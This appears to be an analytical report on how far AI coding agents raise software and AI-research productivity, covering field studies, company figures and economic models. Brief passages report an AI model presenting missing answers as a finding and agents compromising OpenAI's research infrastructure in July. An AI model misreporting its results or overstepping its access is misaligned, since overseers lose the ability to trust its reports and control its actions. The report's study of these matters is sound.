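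The transcripts also leave out work done without Claude Code. In METR's example, a researcher who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is only 2.5 times as productive overall. Even that figure is too high if some of the coding wasn't worth doing. One staff member said they wouldn't have done 3.5 of eight pull requests without AI, and those made up about 47% of the time the eight were estimated to take by hand. In an Anthropic survey, employees said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise.

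For one staff member, the number of lines of code committed each day explained about 46% of the variation in GPT-5's estimates. Some connection is natural, since longer programs usually take longer to write. But if agents write wordier code than people do, this may inflate the estimates as well as the line counts.

### The Codex engineers

Epoch AI used a similar method to study the engineers who build Codex, whose code is public. It collected 7,524 merged pull requests from April 2025 to June 2026 and focused on 41 core contributors. Three AI models estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would have needed to make each change by hand, and Epoch used the middle estimate. It then divided those hours among the days the contributor worked on the change and added up each person's hours for each day.

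| Quarter | Days of work, all contributors | At least 12 estimated hours | At least 24 estimated hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

By the spring of 2026, about 8% of days produced work that, by the models' estimates, would take a person more than 24 hours. Epoch AI compares this with 2% a year earlier, but that 2% represents only two days of work. The rise from about 1% in late 2025 is based on more data and began around the time agents became much more useful.

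The trend in these estimates is more reliable than their level. The three models' estimates ranked the changes in nearly the same order, but for a typical pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the true times were half the middle estimates, a day that seemed to contain 24 hours of work would contain 12, which an engineer could manage by hand. Epoch had no measured times to check the estimates against. It also inferred working days from the dates of commits, so if someone worked on a change for three days and committed it only on the last, all the estimated hours would be counted on that day.

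The most productive days are also a poor guide to the average. In the last quarter, 75% of days contained less than 12 estimated hours of work. Epoch describes its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. Even perfectly accurate estimates would have this problem. For the engineer with the dashboards, they would give 137.5 hours of work for a 40-hour week, a speedup of 3.4, although the work was worth only 1.3 times as much.

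## Does more code lead to more finished software?

A merged pull request usually doesn't reach users until someone combines it with other changes, tests the result and publishes a release, a packaged version that people can install. Several large field studies follow ordinary software work through these later steps and cover far more people than most of the randomised trials. But the developers and companies in them mostly chose whether to use agents, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

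### How a matched event study works

In the largest of these studies, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, along with usage records from Microsoft, GitHub's owner. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who never visibly adopted it and who had opened a pull request exactly one year before the adoption date. They followed both for 30 weeks and compared how much each one's output had changed.

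Suppose an adopter goes from 10 commits a week to 22, a rise of 120%, while the matched developer goes from 10 to 11, a rise of 10%. The estimated effect of the tool is the difference, 110%.

The researchers took their comparison group from the previous year because many developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately. But their estimate can also include the effects of other changes between the two years, such as better chatbots.

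A more serious problem is that developers may adopt an agent just when they have more to do. Someone who installs Claude Code when starting a big project would have written more code anyway. To gauge this distortion, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, were briefly more active, but the effect mostly faded. Adopters of Docker, a tool for packaging software, settled at 23% more commits. Docker may itself be useful, so the researchers treat 23% as an upper limit on the distortion. Interactive agents raised commits by 109%, more than this distortion can explain unless people adopt agents at the start of much longer busy periods.

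### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues compared three kinds of tool: autocomplete (GitHub Copilot as it existed in 2022), interactive agents, which work alongside a developer, and autonomous agents, which take a task and return a pull request. The table shows the change in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column counts only what autonomous agents produced themselves, which is in addition to the other gains.

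| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

Adding the columns gives the paper's main result, which is that developers using all three tools change 17 times as many lines of code but publish only 1.3 times as many releases. No single group of developers showed this combined effect, because the autocomplete figures come from different people measured three years earlier.

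The percentages are also averages across people, so developers who do little count as much as those who do a lot. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their total output rises by only 11%. With interactive agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits and the most active quarter made 62% more. The increase in total code is therefore probably smaller than the percentages in the table.

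The release figures may be too low. To calculate a percentage change, the researchers had to exclude everyone without a release in the weeks before adoption, including people whose first release came after they got an agent. Many websites and internal tools also change continuously without a formal release on GitHub. Releases were still rising gradually during the 30 weeks, so some of the extra code may have led to releases later.

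The effect may also have grown since. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Everyone in the study had started using their tools by the end of that year.

The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 before agents became common to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions and Android apps also increased, though the rise for Android was modest and followed a long decline. But Demirer and colleagues found that total use of each month's new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the three stores. They measured use by ratings for iPhone apps and by downloads in the other two stores.

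The share of new iPhone apps that failed to get ten ratings within three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The researchers conclude that the extra apps aren't giving people better matches for their tastes either. That may go too far, because the number of apps that find an audience can grow while their share falls. If the number of new apps doubled and the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, a third more apps would still find an audience. The extra apps may be worse, or people may have too little time and attention to discover them, and the data can't show which.

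### What happened inside companies

Many GitHub developers are hobbyists, so their gains may be a poor guide to those of full-time engineers. In early 2026, Microsoft offered its engineers two command-line agents, Claude Code and a version of GitHub Copilot. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied active engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January. It compared them with colleagues who never tried the tools. It used 15 months of earlier data to work out how the two groups' output normally moved together, and from this predicted how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without the agents.

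Over the next 16 weeks, adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding command-line agents to older AI tools.

When the researchers treated October 2025 as the rollout date, they found no effect (−1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to +8.6%). This suggests the adopters weren't already pulling ahead, although some may have adopted an agent in January because they were starting a busy project.

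Engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on at least five days than in weeks when they didn't use one. This comparison is weaker evidence, because engineers have more reasons to use an agent in weeks when they do a lot of coding. The researchers also found a larger gain for Copilot than for Claude Code. They work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced their choices. The engineers may also have used the two agents for different tasks.

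Murphy-Hill and colleagues didn't measure whether the extra pull requests led to more finished features. Chen and Stratton's study of 718 companies did, and found a similar rise in pull requests (23%). Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, reports that lines of code rose by 30% and commits by 20% after companies introduced agents. But there was no statistically significant change in the rate at which companies resolved the requests and larger features on their task lists. The size and complexity of these items didn't change either, so companies don't seem to have used the extra code to take on bigger ones.

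Some of the extra code may have gone into useful work that wasn't on a task list, such as small internal tools. The lack of a significant change also doesn't rule out a modest gain. Still, measuring output by pull requests would have shown an improvement of almost a quarter, even though the number of completed features did not clearly increase.

### Code quality in open-source projects

In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) compared open-source projects before and after their first pull request from an agent, which in most cases came in mid-2025. They matched each project with others that had similar histories and used the same programming language. Agents were the first visible AI tool in 401 projects, while developers in another 117 had already used an editor with built-in AI.

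| Monthly change after the first agent pull request | Agents came first | AI editor came first |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% |
| Lines of code added | +77% | −6% |
| Warnings from automatic code checks | +18% | +19% |
| Complexity of the code | +35% | +43% |

Projects that already used AI editors seem to have gained almost nothing in speed from agents. But this group is small, and given the standard error, the change in commits could be anything from a fall of about 14% to a rise of about 23%. These projects were also larger and more popular, so maintainers may have been more cautious about what they merged. The Microsoft engineers had used AI in their editors for years and still merged more pull requests with agents, perhaps because they had newer models.

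Complexity here is a program's estimate of how hard the code is for a person to follow. It rose in both groups, even after the researchers adjusted for the amount of code. More complex code can slow down later work, so some of the early gain may be lost later. The evidence for a causal effect is weaker for complexity than for speed, because in the projects with AI editors, complexity was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request.

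### Why gains shrink on the way to users

Writing code is only part of the work of making software. If coding takes up a share $s$ of the work and becomes $k$ times faster while everything else stays the same, then

$$\text{overall speedup} = \frac{1}{(1 - s) + s/k}$$

By Amdahl's law, if coding is 30% of the work and becomes five times faster, the overall speedup is $1/(0.7 + 0.06)$, or about 1.3. Even if coding took no time at all, the speedup would be only 1.4. The 30% is in line with an estimate by the consultancy Bain, cited in the blog post *93 of developers use ai coding tools. productivity hasnt moved*, that writing and testing code makes up 25% to 35% of software development.

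The remaining work may also grow. Suppose code review was originally 20% of the work, and reviewing more code that is less familiar takes 50% longer. Coding then takes 0.06 of the original total time, review 0.3 and everything else 0.5. These add up to 0.86, so the speedup falls to under 1.2.

Review seems to be taking longer. In the companies Chen and Stratton studied, the time between submitting a pull request and merging it rose by 49%. Reviewers asked for changes almost twice as often and left 35% more comments per pull request. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

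A moderate increase in pull requests can cause a large delay. In a simple model of a queue, where pull requests arrive at random and review times vary, the average time from submission to decision is

$$\frac{t}{1 - u}$$

where $t$ is the average time a review takes and $u$ is the share of the reviewer's available time that is in use. If $u$ is 60%, a one-hour review takes 2.5 hours including the wait. With 23% more pull requests, $u$ rises to about 74% and the total to 3.8 hours, an increase of 53%. If the number of pull requests doubled, they would arrive faster than the reviewer could deal with them, and the queue would keep growing.

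Testing and integration have similar limits. Two changes that work separately can fail together, and someone has to work out why. People also have to decide what to build, and an agent doesn't help much if it quickly writes the wrong feature. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company in July and August 2026. Of those asked, 56% agreed that they now spend more effort checking that a pull request addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed. More people agreed than disagreed that pull request authors now discuss designs with them less in advance, so some of these decisions may now be made during review.

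Demirer and colleagues built a model in which each stage, from lines of code to releases, combines the previous stage's output with human effort. When one stage's output grows by a factor $A$ and human effort at the next stage stays fixed, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1 - \theta)\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $\theta$ describes how strongly the next stage depends on the previous one, and $\rho$ describes how easily extra output from the previous stage can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are $\theta = 0.75$ and $\rho = -3$, which mean that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. With these values, an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of files changed by only 59%. Applying the formula at each later stage gives only a 9% increase in releases.

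Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, which is above the model's 9% limit for a tool that only writes code. They probably also helped with later stages, for example by running tests or explaining changes to a reviewer. As Demirer and colleagues say, the model is very simplified, and it uses the same two values at every stage. Its limit is useful mainly for showing how quickly a large gain in code can shrink in later stages.

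### Can companies remove the bottleneck?

Companies may reorganise, and agents may take over review as well. In the earlier example, if review were also five times faster, half of the original work would be faster and the overall speedup would be about 1.7 instead of 1.3. Autonomous agents already open pull requests as well as write code, which probably explains why they increased pull requests more than commits.

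AI can review code quickly. Selvanayagam (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, collected 248,641 pull requests that AI had both written and reviewed. The median wait for a first AI review was 1.2 minutes when the writing and reviewing agents were different products and 4.7 minutes when they were the same product. Such reviews are still a minority. Organizations also differ on human review. The software company StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review their code, according to Newman and colleagues, but the guidelines of Debian, a free operating system, require human review of every pull request.

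About 80% of the companies in Chen and Stratton's study used some AI review by March 2026, but AI wrote only 23% of review comments. Companies had also increased the share of their staff who reviewed code by 14%, which helps with the backlog of code awaiting review but takes people away from other work.

It is still unclear how much AI review helps. Newman and colleagues found that people who used it had no less difficulty keeping up with pull requests than people who didn't. Reviewers with the longest queues may be the most likely to try AI, which would hide a benefit. Respondents gave higher ratings to changes in how the company worked, such as writing down unwritten knowledge for AI tools to use or making authors check their code before submitting it. These changes take time, so the studies from 2025 and early 2026 may understate what companies can eventually gain from the same agents.

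Skipping review would remove the delay immediately, but mistakes that a reviewer would have caught could then reach users. An AI reviewer may miss the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the code. Companies can probably accept these risks for an internal dashboard sooner than for a payment system, so review is likely to stop delaying some kinds of software well before others. AI research has different slow steps, such as waiting for computing power, which faster code review would not remove.

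### Profits and national productivity

If agents were greatly increasing the output of useful software, the benefits might eventually appear in company profits or national statistics, but there is little sign of this yet. In the 2026 McKinsey survey, 37% of respondents said AI had at least some effect on their company's operating profit, the same share as a year earlier. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year before, a growth rate near the bottom of the range for the past two years.

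Profits are a poor test because competition can pass the benefit on to customers. If every software company can build a feature for half the old cost, prices may fall until profits return to their old level. Some of the savings also go to AI companies as payment for tokens. The survey covers every use of AI, so failed projects elsewhere in a company could offset a coding team's success in the results.

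National productivity covers much more than programming. Suppose programmers account for 2% of an economy's output and agents make them 25% more productive in a single year. National productivity would rise by about half a percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from normal yearly variation. Statisticians also commonly value software that a company writes for its own use at its production cost. If agents let the company write the same program with half the labour, measured software output could fall even though the program is just as useful.

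A jump in national productivity would be equally hard to interpret. It could come from new data centres, a recovery in demand or companies laying off their least productive workers, without any improvement in how people write software.

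## How are the AI companies using agents in their own research?

Profits and national statistics are too broad to show what agents do for the relatively few people who build leading AI models. Studies of programmers are more relevant, but AI companies' staff differ from ordinary customers in ways that could make agents more or less useful to them.

Staff at AI companies often get new models first, as Anthropic's researchers did with Mythos Preview, and they have large token budgets. The Rundown AI, a technology news outlet, points out that early access gives the companies time to build research methods around a new model, while the budgets let them use those methods at scale. Their agents can also work directly on internal systems, as Claude did when it traced the crashing training jobs on Anthropic's cluster. The in-house tool isn't always the best one. Google lets some employees of its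 AI lab, Google DeepMind, use Anthropic's Claude Code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

But research is often harder to check than ordinary software. An engineer at a bank can test whether a payment goes through, while a researcher trying a new training method doesn't know the right answer in advance and can mistake a bug for a discovery. In Epoch AI's test, for example, GPT-6 Astra presented missing answers as a finding. Customers' results can't show which of these differences matters more, so the companies' own records are worth examining.

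### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

The most detailed public record is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). It covers most agent use in OpenAI's research organisation, including use by people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth of tokens a day. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. These amounts are what a customer would pay at list prices, and OpenAI's own costs may be much lower.

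The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) put the median at $14 a day in late March. It then rose more than 40-fold in under five months, but the typical researcher was barely using agents when the rise began. Claude Code was already bringing in over $2.5 billion a year by then, which means many customers took up agents before the typical OpenAI researcher did. Willison (2026) remarked that agents took off at OpenAI in 2026, as they did nearly everywhere else. OpenAI's engineers moved earlier than its researchers. By December 2025, the average engineer had shifted most of their use of the company's products to Codex, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*.

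OpenAI also calculated that for every eight-hour day of human work in its research organisation, agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days, or 24.8 hours. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the new figure includes the time of subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to handle part of a job. One agent per researcher running day and night would account for almost all of the 24.8 hours, as would three agents per researcher running only during working hours.

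Like token use, running time includes failed attempts, so it measures effort, not results. Use also varies widely around the average. A researcher at the 90th percentile uses over 11 times as many tokens by value as the median researcher. Among all OpenAI employees who used Codex on a given day in June, those at the 99th percentile regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work, equivalent to two and a half agents running nonstop.

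### What the agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI sorted its researchers' tokens by type of work, using Epoch AI's six-phase classification: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running experiments and hardware, analysing results, and communicating them. In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the tokens agents produced.

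Token counts probably understate the importance of planning. A decision to abandon a project might take a few hundred tokens and save weeks of work, while the code for a minor experiment could take hundreds of thousands. Token shares might therefore hardly change even if agents had begun to influence such decisions. OpenAI separately says that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, which is better evidence of who makes these decisions than planning's small share of tokens.

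Some of the more persuasive evidence concerns technical support at OpenAI, where several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions to work on other improvements. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions went instead. Researchers had little reason to ask colleagues less often unless they were getting usable answers elsewhere, so these declines suggest that agents have replaced some human work. The evidence covers only troubleshooting, where a researcher can quickly see whether a fix works.

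Researchers at OpenAI are also running more experiments. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The number rose along with the use of Codex, but OpenAI's computing power also grew a lot in that time. An experimenter with twice as many chips could run twice as many experiments of the same size without an agent's help.

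An episode in August suggests that computing power was scarce. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research systems after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed. Growth in work on other models offset about 85% of that drop, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting or could set up new ones within days, perhaps with agents' help.

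### How often researchers have to step in

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several levels of difficulty, which the company defined by how long a person would need for the task. But researchers still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

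The interventions behind that figure could range from a one-line reminder to use another dataset to the insight that solved the problem. OpenAI also left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. It is often harder to tell whether a new explanation for a strange result is right than whether a crashed program now runs, so the success rates probably describe the part of research that is easier to check.

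The need for steering fits with OpenAI's announcement that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by September. The company defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Code at Anthropic

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code's first release in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. It says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, so they have less reason to inflate the count.

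Together, the two figures show that most of the code Claude writes doesn't replace code that engineers used to write. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and now merges 800, of which Claude wrote at least 640. Even if Claude has taken over all 100 of the original lines, at least 540 of its lines are additional. The 80% share therefore doesn't mean that Claude has taken over 80% of engineers' old work. The figures also don't measure how much the extra code is worth to research.

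Some of the extra work was clearly useful. In April, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. At 250 working days a year, that is about a day and a quarter per fix, which seems reasonable for bugs in other people's code. But Anthropic says this work wouldn't have happened without Claude, so the company didn't save four years of an engineer's salary.

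Anthropic also used Claude to judge whether Claude Code sessions succeeded. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Anthropic's standard is stricter than OpenAI's in one respect, because a session that needed corrections doesn't count as a success. The rate can also change because staff ask for different things, and a model may overrate the work of another copy of itself.

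### Research judgement at Anthropic

In April 2026, Anthropic published results from a research project that Claude-powered agents ran with little human direction. The agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured progress by how much of the performance gap was closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power.

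The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Because the agents had a numerical score to improve, they could try many ideas and see immediately which ones helped. The method they found didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale production models, where an improvement would matter most to the company.

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose a good next step. Its researchers took 129 moments from real sessions in which a person had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked several models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the models' answers with the person's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026.

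These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If researchers chose badly one time in five, a model that did as well as Mythos Preview on those decisions and won 20% of the rest would beat the researcher about 29% of the time overall. How often researchers actually choose badly is unknown. The models' suggestions could still help, but only if the researcher can tell when to take them.

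### From 4 times to 12 times

In March, Anthropic asked research staff to compare their output using Mythos Preview with their output using no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Their median estimate was four times as much output with Mythos Preview. Specifying those projects should make people less likely to count work they do only because AI has made it quick. Anthropic still expects that the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

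By the autumn the estimates were much higher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, cites informal self-reports from Anthropic staff of a roughly 12-fold gain from the company's internal models. Cotra's own rough calculation from measured progress gave a gain of about 10-fold, a figure Cotra calls very uncertain.

Better models probably explain some of the increase since March. But an informal report is weaker evidence than a poll with fixed wording, and it is getting harder to compare working with AI to working without it. One Anthropic employee said in the spring that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months, so they could only guess how fast they would be without AI.

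By Amdahl's law, a 12-fold gain across a person's whole job would also require that work AI cannot shorten, such as meetings or careful thought, take up less than 40 minutes of an eight-hour day. For a fourfold gain, the limit is two hours. People can get around the limit by changing how they work, for instance by asking an agent a question instead of holding a meeting. Still, some of the staff were probably thinking mainly of tasks they hand to agents.

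### Google's figures

Google's figures look more modest, partly because it counts different things. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it (EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026)). The share had been 25% in October 2024. These figures cover the whole company, most of which doesn't build AI models. Google also reported that developers working with agents had completed one complex code migration six times as fast as would have been possible a year earlier.

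In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report on its new model, found that AI was automating some parts of AI research but that people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Both can be true because a person can direct a change even when AI writes every line of it.

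### Why the companies' figures don't line up

| | Share of code from AI | Evidence on human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Roughly 80%, including code that AI co-authored (April) | A person intervened in over half of successful tasks of four to eight hours |
| Anthropic | Over 80% of merged code (May) | 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks succeeded without corrections |
| Google | 75% of new code, across the company (April) | About 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute |

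OpenAI's figure comes from its president, Greg Brockman, as reported in *RSI Is the New AGI*, a DeepLearning.AI article. It may well be lower than Anthropic's if both used the same definition, because code can count as co-authored even if a person wrote much of it. Anthropic's figure also depends on what it includes. The company's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code that never reach production.

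The figures on human involvement differ even more. If an agent fixes a bug in a training program after a researcher tells it to look in a different file, each company would add the code to AI's share, because the agent wrote all of it. But OpenAI would count the task as a success with one intervention, Anthropic wouldn't count the session as a success, and Google would put the change among the 88%. The figures therefore don't show that Anthropic's agents work alone far more often than Google's.

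### What the companies gain and risk by publishing

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell coding agents, so evidence that their own researchers rely on them is good advertising. OpenAI repeats the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in *The work now within reach*, a business post that also explains that customers can spend more as they find more value. Both companies therefore have a reason to publish whichever measures have risen fastest.

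OpenAI also disclosed things that would be unlikely to appear in an advertisement. It said that agents had compromised its research infrastructure in July and that it had paused some training as a result. Fortune (2026) called OpenAI's account unusually detailed and noted its admission that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Such disclosures could lead to tighter regulation, though OpenAI says it favours requiring companies to track their progress publicly.

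Anthropic's large numbers support its policy proposals as well as its sales. It wants governments and companies to have a way to slow AI development if necessary, and the case for that is stronger if AI is already speeding up research. But large numbers also bring Anthropic closer to a threshold in its own safety policy for when AI dramatically speeds up AI progress.

Google published its two sets of figures for different reasons. In April it was showing how thoroughly it had adopted AI, and a high share of AI-generated code made the company look advanced. In October it was assessing the risk that AI would accelerate AI research, and continued human involvement was reassuring. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), an article in The News International, reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor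 in its growing capabilities in a November interview. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists build its successors, which is a much looser meaning than AI building them itself.

### What sales figures miss

The companies' researchers account for so little of the market that sales would barely reflect their work even if they paid full price. In an imaginary research organisation of 1,000 people whose token use matches OpenAI's, at least 100 people use $7,000 or more of tokens a day and at least 400 others use $600 or more. That is at least $940,000 a day, or $235 million over 250 working days, which is about 0.6% of OpenAI's reported $40 billion run rate. The true total could be several times higher and still be only a few percent of the run rate. In practice this use brings in no revenue, because OpenAI is using its own models.

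Internal use can also grow at a very different rate from sales. Between late March and mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher's daily token use rose more than 40-fold, while the combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic roughly doubled. Sales figures alone would not have shown how quickly agents were spreading through OpenAI's research organisation, or that the agents were writing code and monitoring runs far more than making plans.

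Those records don't show that the research itself went faster. OpenAI says the goal of its research is to integrate new improvements into its core models, and warns that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process. Counting the improvements that reach a core model, and the staff time and computing power each one took, would measure research output better than counting tokens, lines of code or experiments.

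## How much does faster coding speed up research?

Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer isn't an eightfold rise in research, because researchers produce more than code. Economists handle such problems with a production function, a formula that gives output from the amounts of each input. In July 2026 Kwa used one to estimate researcher uplift from Anthropic's figure.

An uplift of 3 speeds up research more than tripling the staff would, because extra people have to coordinate and some of them try the same ideas.

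### From code to research output

Kwa divides research into coding and everything else, and combines the two with the Cobb-Douglas function, the simplest standard formula for two inputs:

$$Y = C^{b} \times O^{1-b}$$

Here $Y$ is research output, $C$ is the amount of code, $O$ is the amount of other work, and $b$ is the share of time that coding took before AI. If $b$ is 0.5, doubling the code while other work stays the same raises output by 41%, and doubling both doubles output.

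Now suppose AI multiplies the amount of code by $M$ while other work stays the same. Researcher uplift, $U$, is the new output divided by the old:

$$U = \frac{(MC)^{b} \times O^{1-b}}{C^{b} \times O^{1-b}} = M^{b}$$

With $M = 8$ and $b = 0.5$, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values people said were reasonable, but is quite unsure of it.

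The formula also explains why the time spent on other work can stay the same. When coding gets faster, an hour of it produces more code, but each additional line is worth less, and under Cobb-Douglas these effects cancel out. A researcher who used to code for 20 hours of a 40-hour week should still code for 20 hours and have 20 left for everything else.

### Why the choice of formula hardly matters here

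Cobb-Douglas assumes a particular answer to the question of how well code can make up for a shortage of other work. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. It is high if a researcher can get by with less careful thought by quickly programming ten experiments instead of choosing the best one. It is low if somebody has to think hard about the result of every experiment, so that extra programs just pile up. Cobb-Douglas is the case where $\sigma = 1$, and the general formula is

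$$Y = \left[b\,C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-b)\,O^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Let $g$ be the task speedup for coding. If researchers divide their time to get the most research done, then

$$U = \left[b\,g^{\sigma-1} + (1-b)\right]^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

Anthropic published $M$ but not $g$, so for each value of $\sigma$, Kwa found the $g$ that would produce eight times as much code and then calculated the uplift. The last column of the table shows the uplift the same formula would give if Anthropic had instead reported that coding was eight times as fast per hour.

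| Elasticity ($\sigma$) | Coding speedup needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift from 8 times the code | Uplift from coding 8 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 | 5.70 |

If the elasticity is low, researchers spend much less time coding, so agents must have made coding far faster for them to produce eight times the code. If it is high, they spend most of the week coding, and a smaller speedup explains the same output. The calculated uplift is similar in both cases. The amount of code people produced is therefore more useful to know than how fast they produced it, because the amount also reflects how they chose to spend their time.

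The uplift is least sensitive to the elasticity when $M$ is about 7.4 ($e^2$), which happens to be close to 8. If code output reached 50 times its old level, the estimate would range from 3.7 at an elasticity of 0.5 to 13.5 at an elasticity of 2, so this shortcut will become less useful as agents write more code.

Kwa also argues that the eightfold rise rules out strict complements ($\sigma = 0$), where every program needs a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding took no time, a researcher who used to spend half the week on other work could at most double that work, and so would need only twice as much code. Kwa thinks the elasticity is probably at least 0.5, because a lower value would mean that coding had become more than 23 times as fast and took up less than 17% of researchers' time.

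That argument assumes that research needs all the code people write. Someone who believes in a strict bottleneck could accept the same figures and conclude that three quarters of Anthropic's code is surplus. To settle this, Anthropic would have to publish data on how its researchers' use of their time has changed, or let someone judge what the extra code is for.

### Is eight times the code eight times the work?

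Agents may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI added about 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase, which lowers the uplift to 2.1. The uplift is 2.6 at the low end of the interval and 1.8 at the high end.

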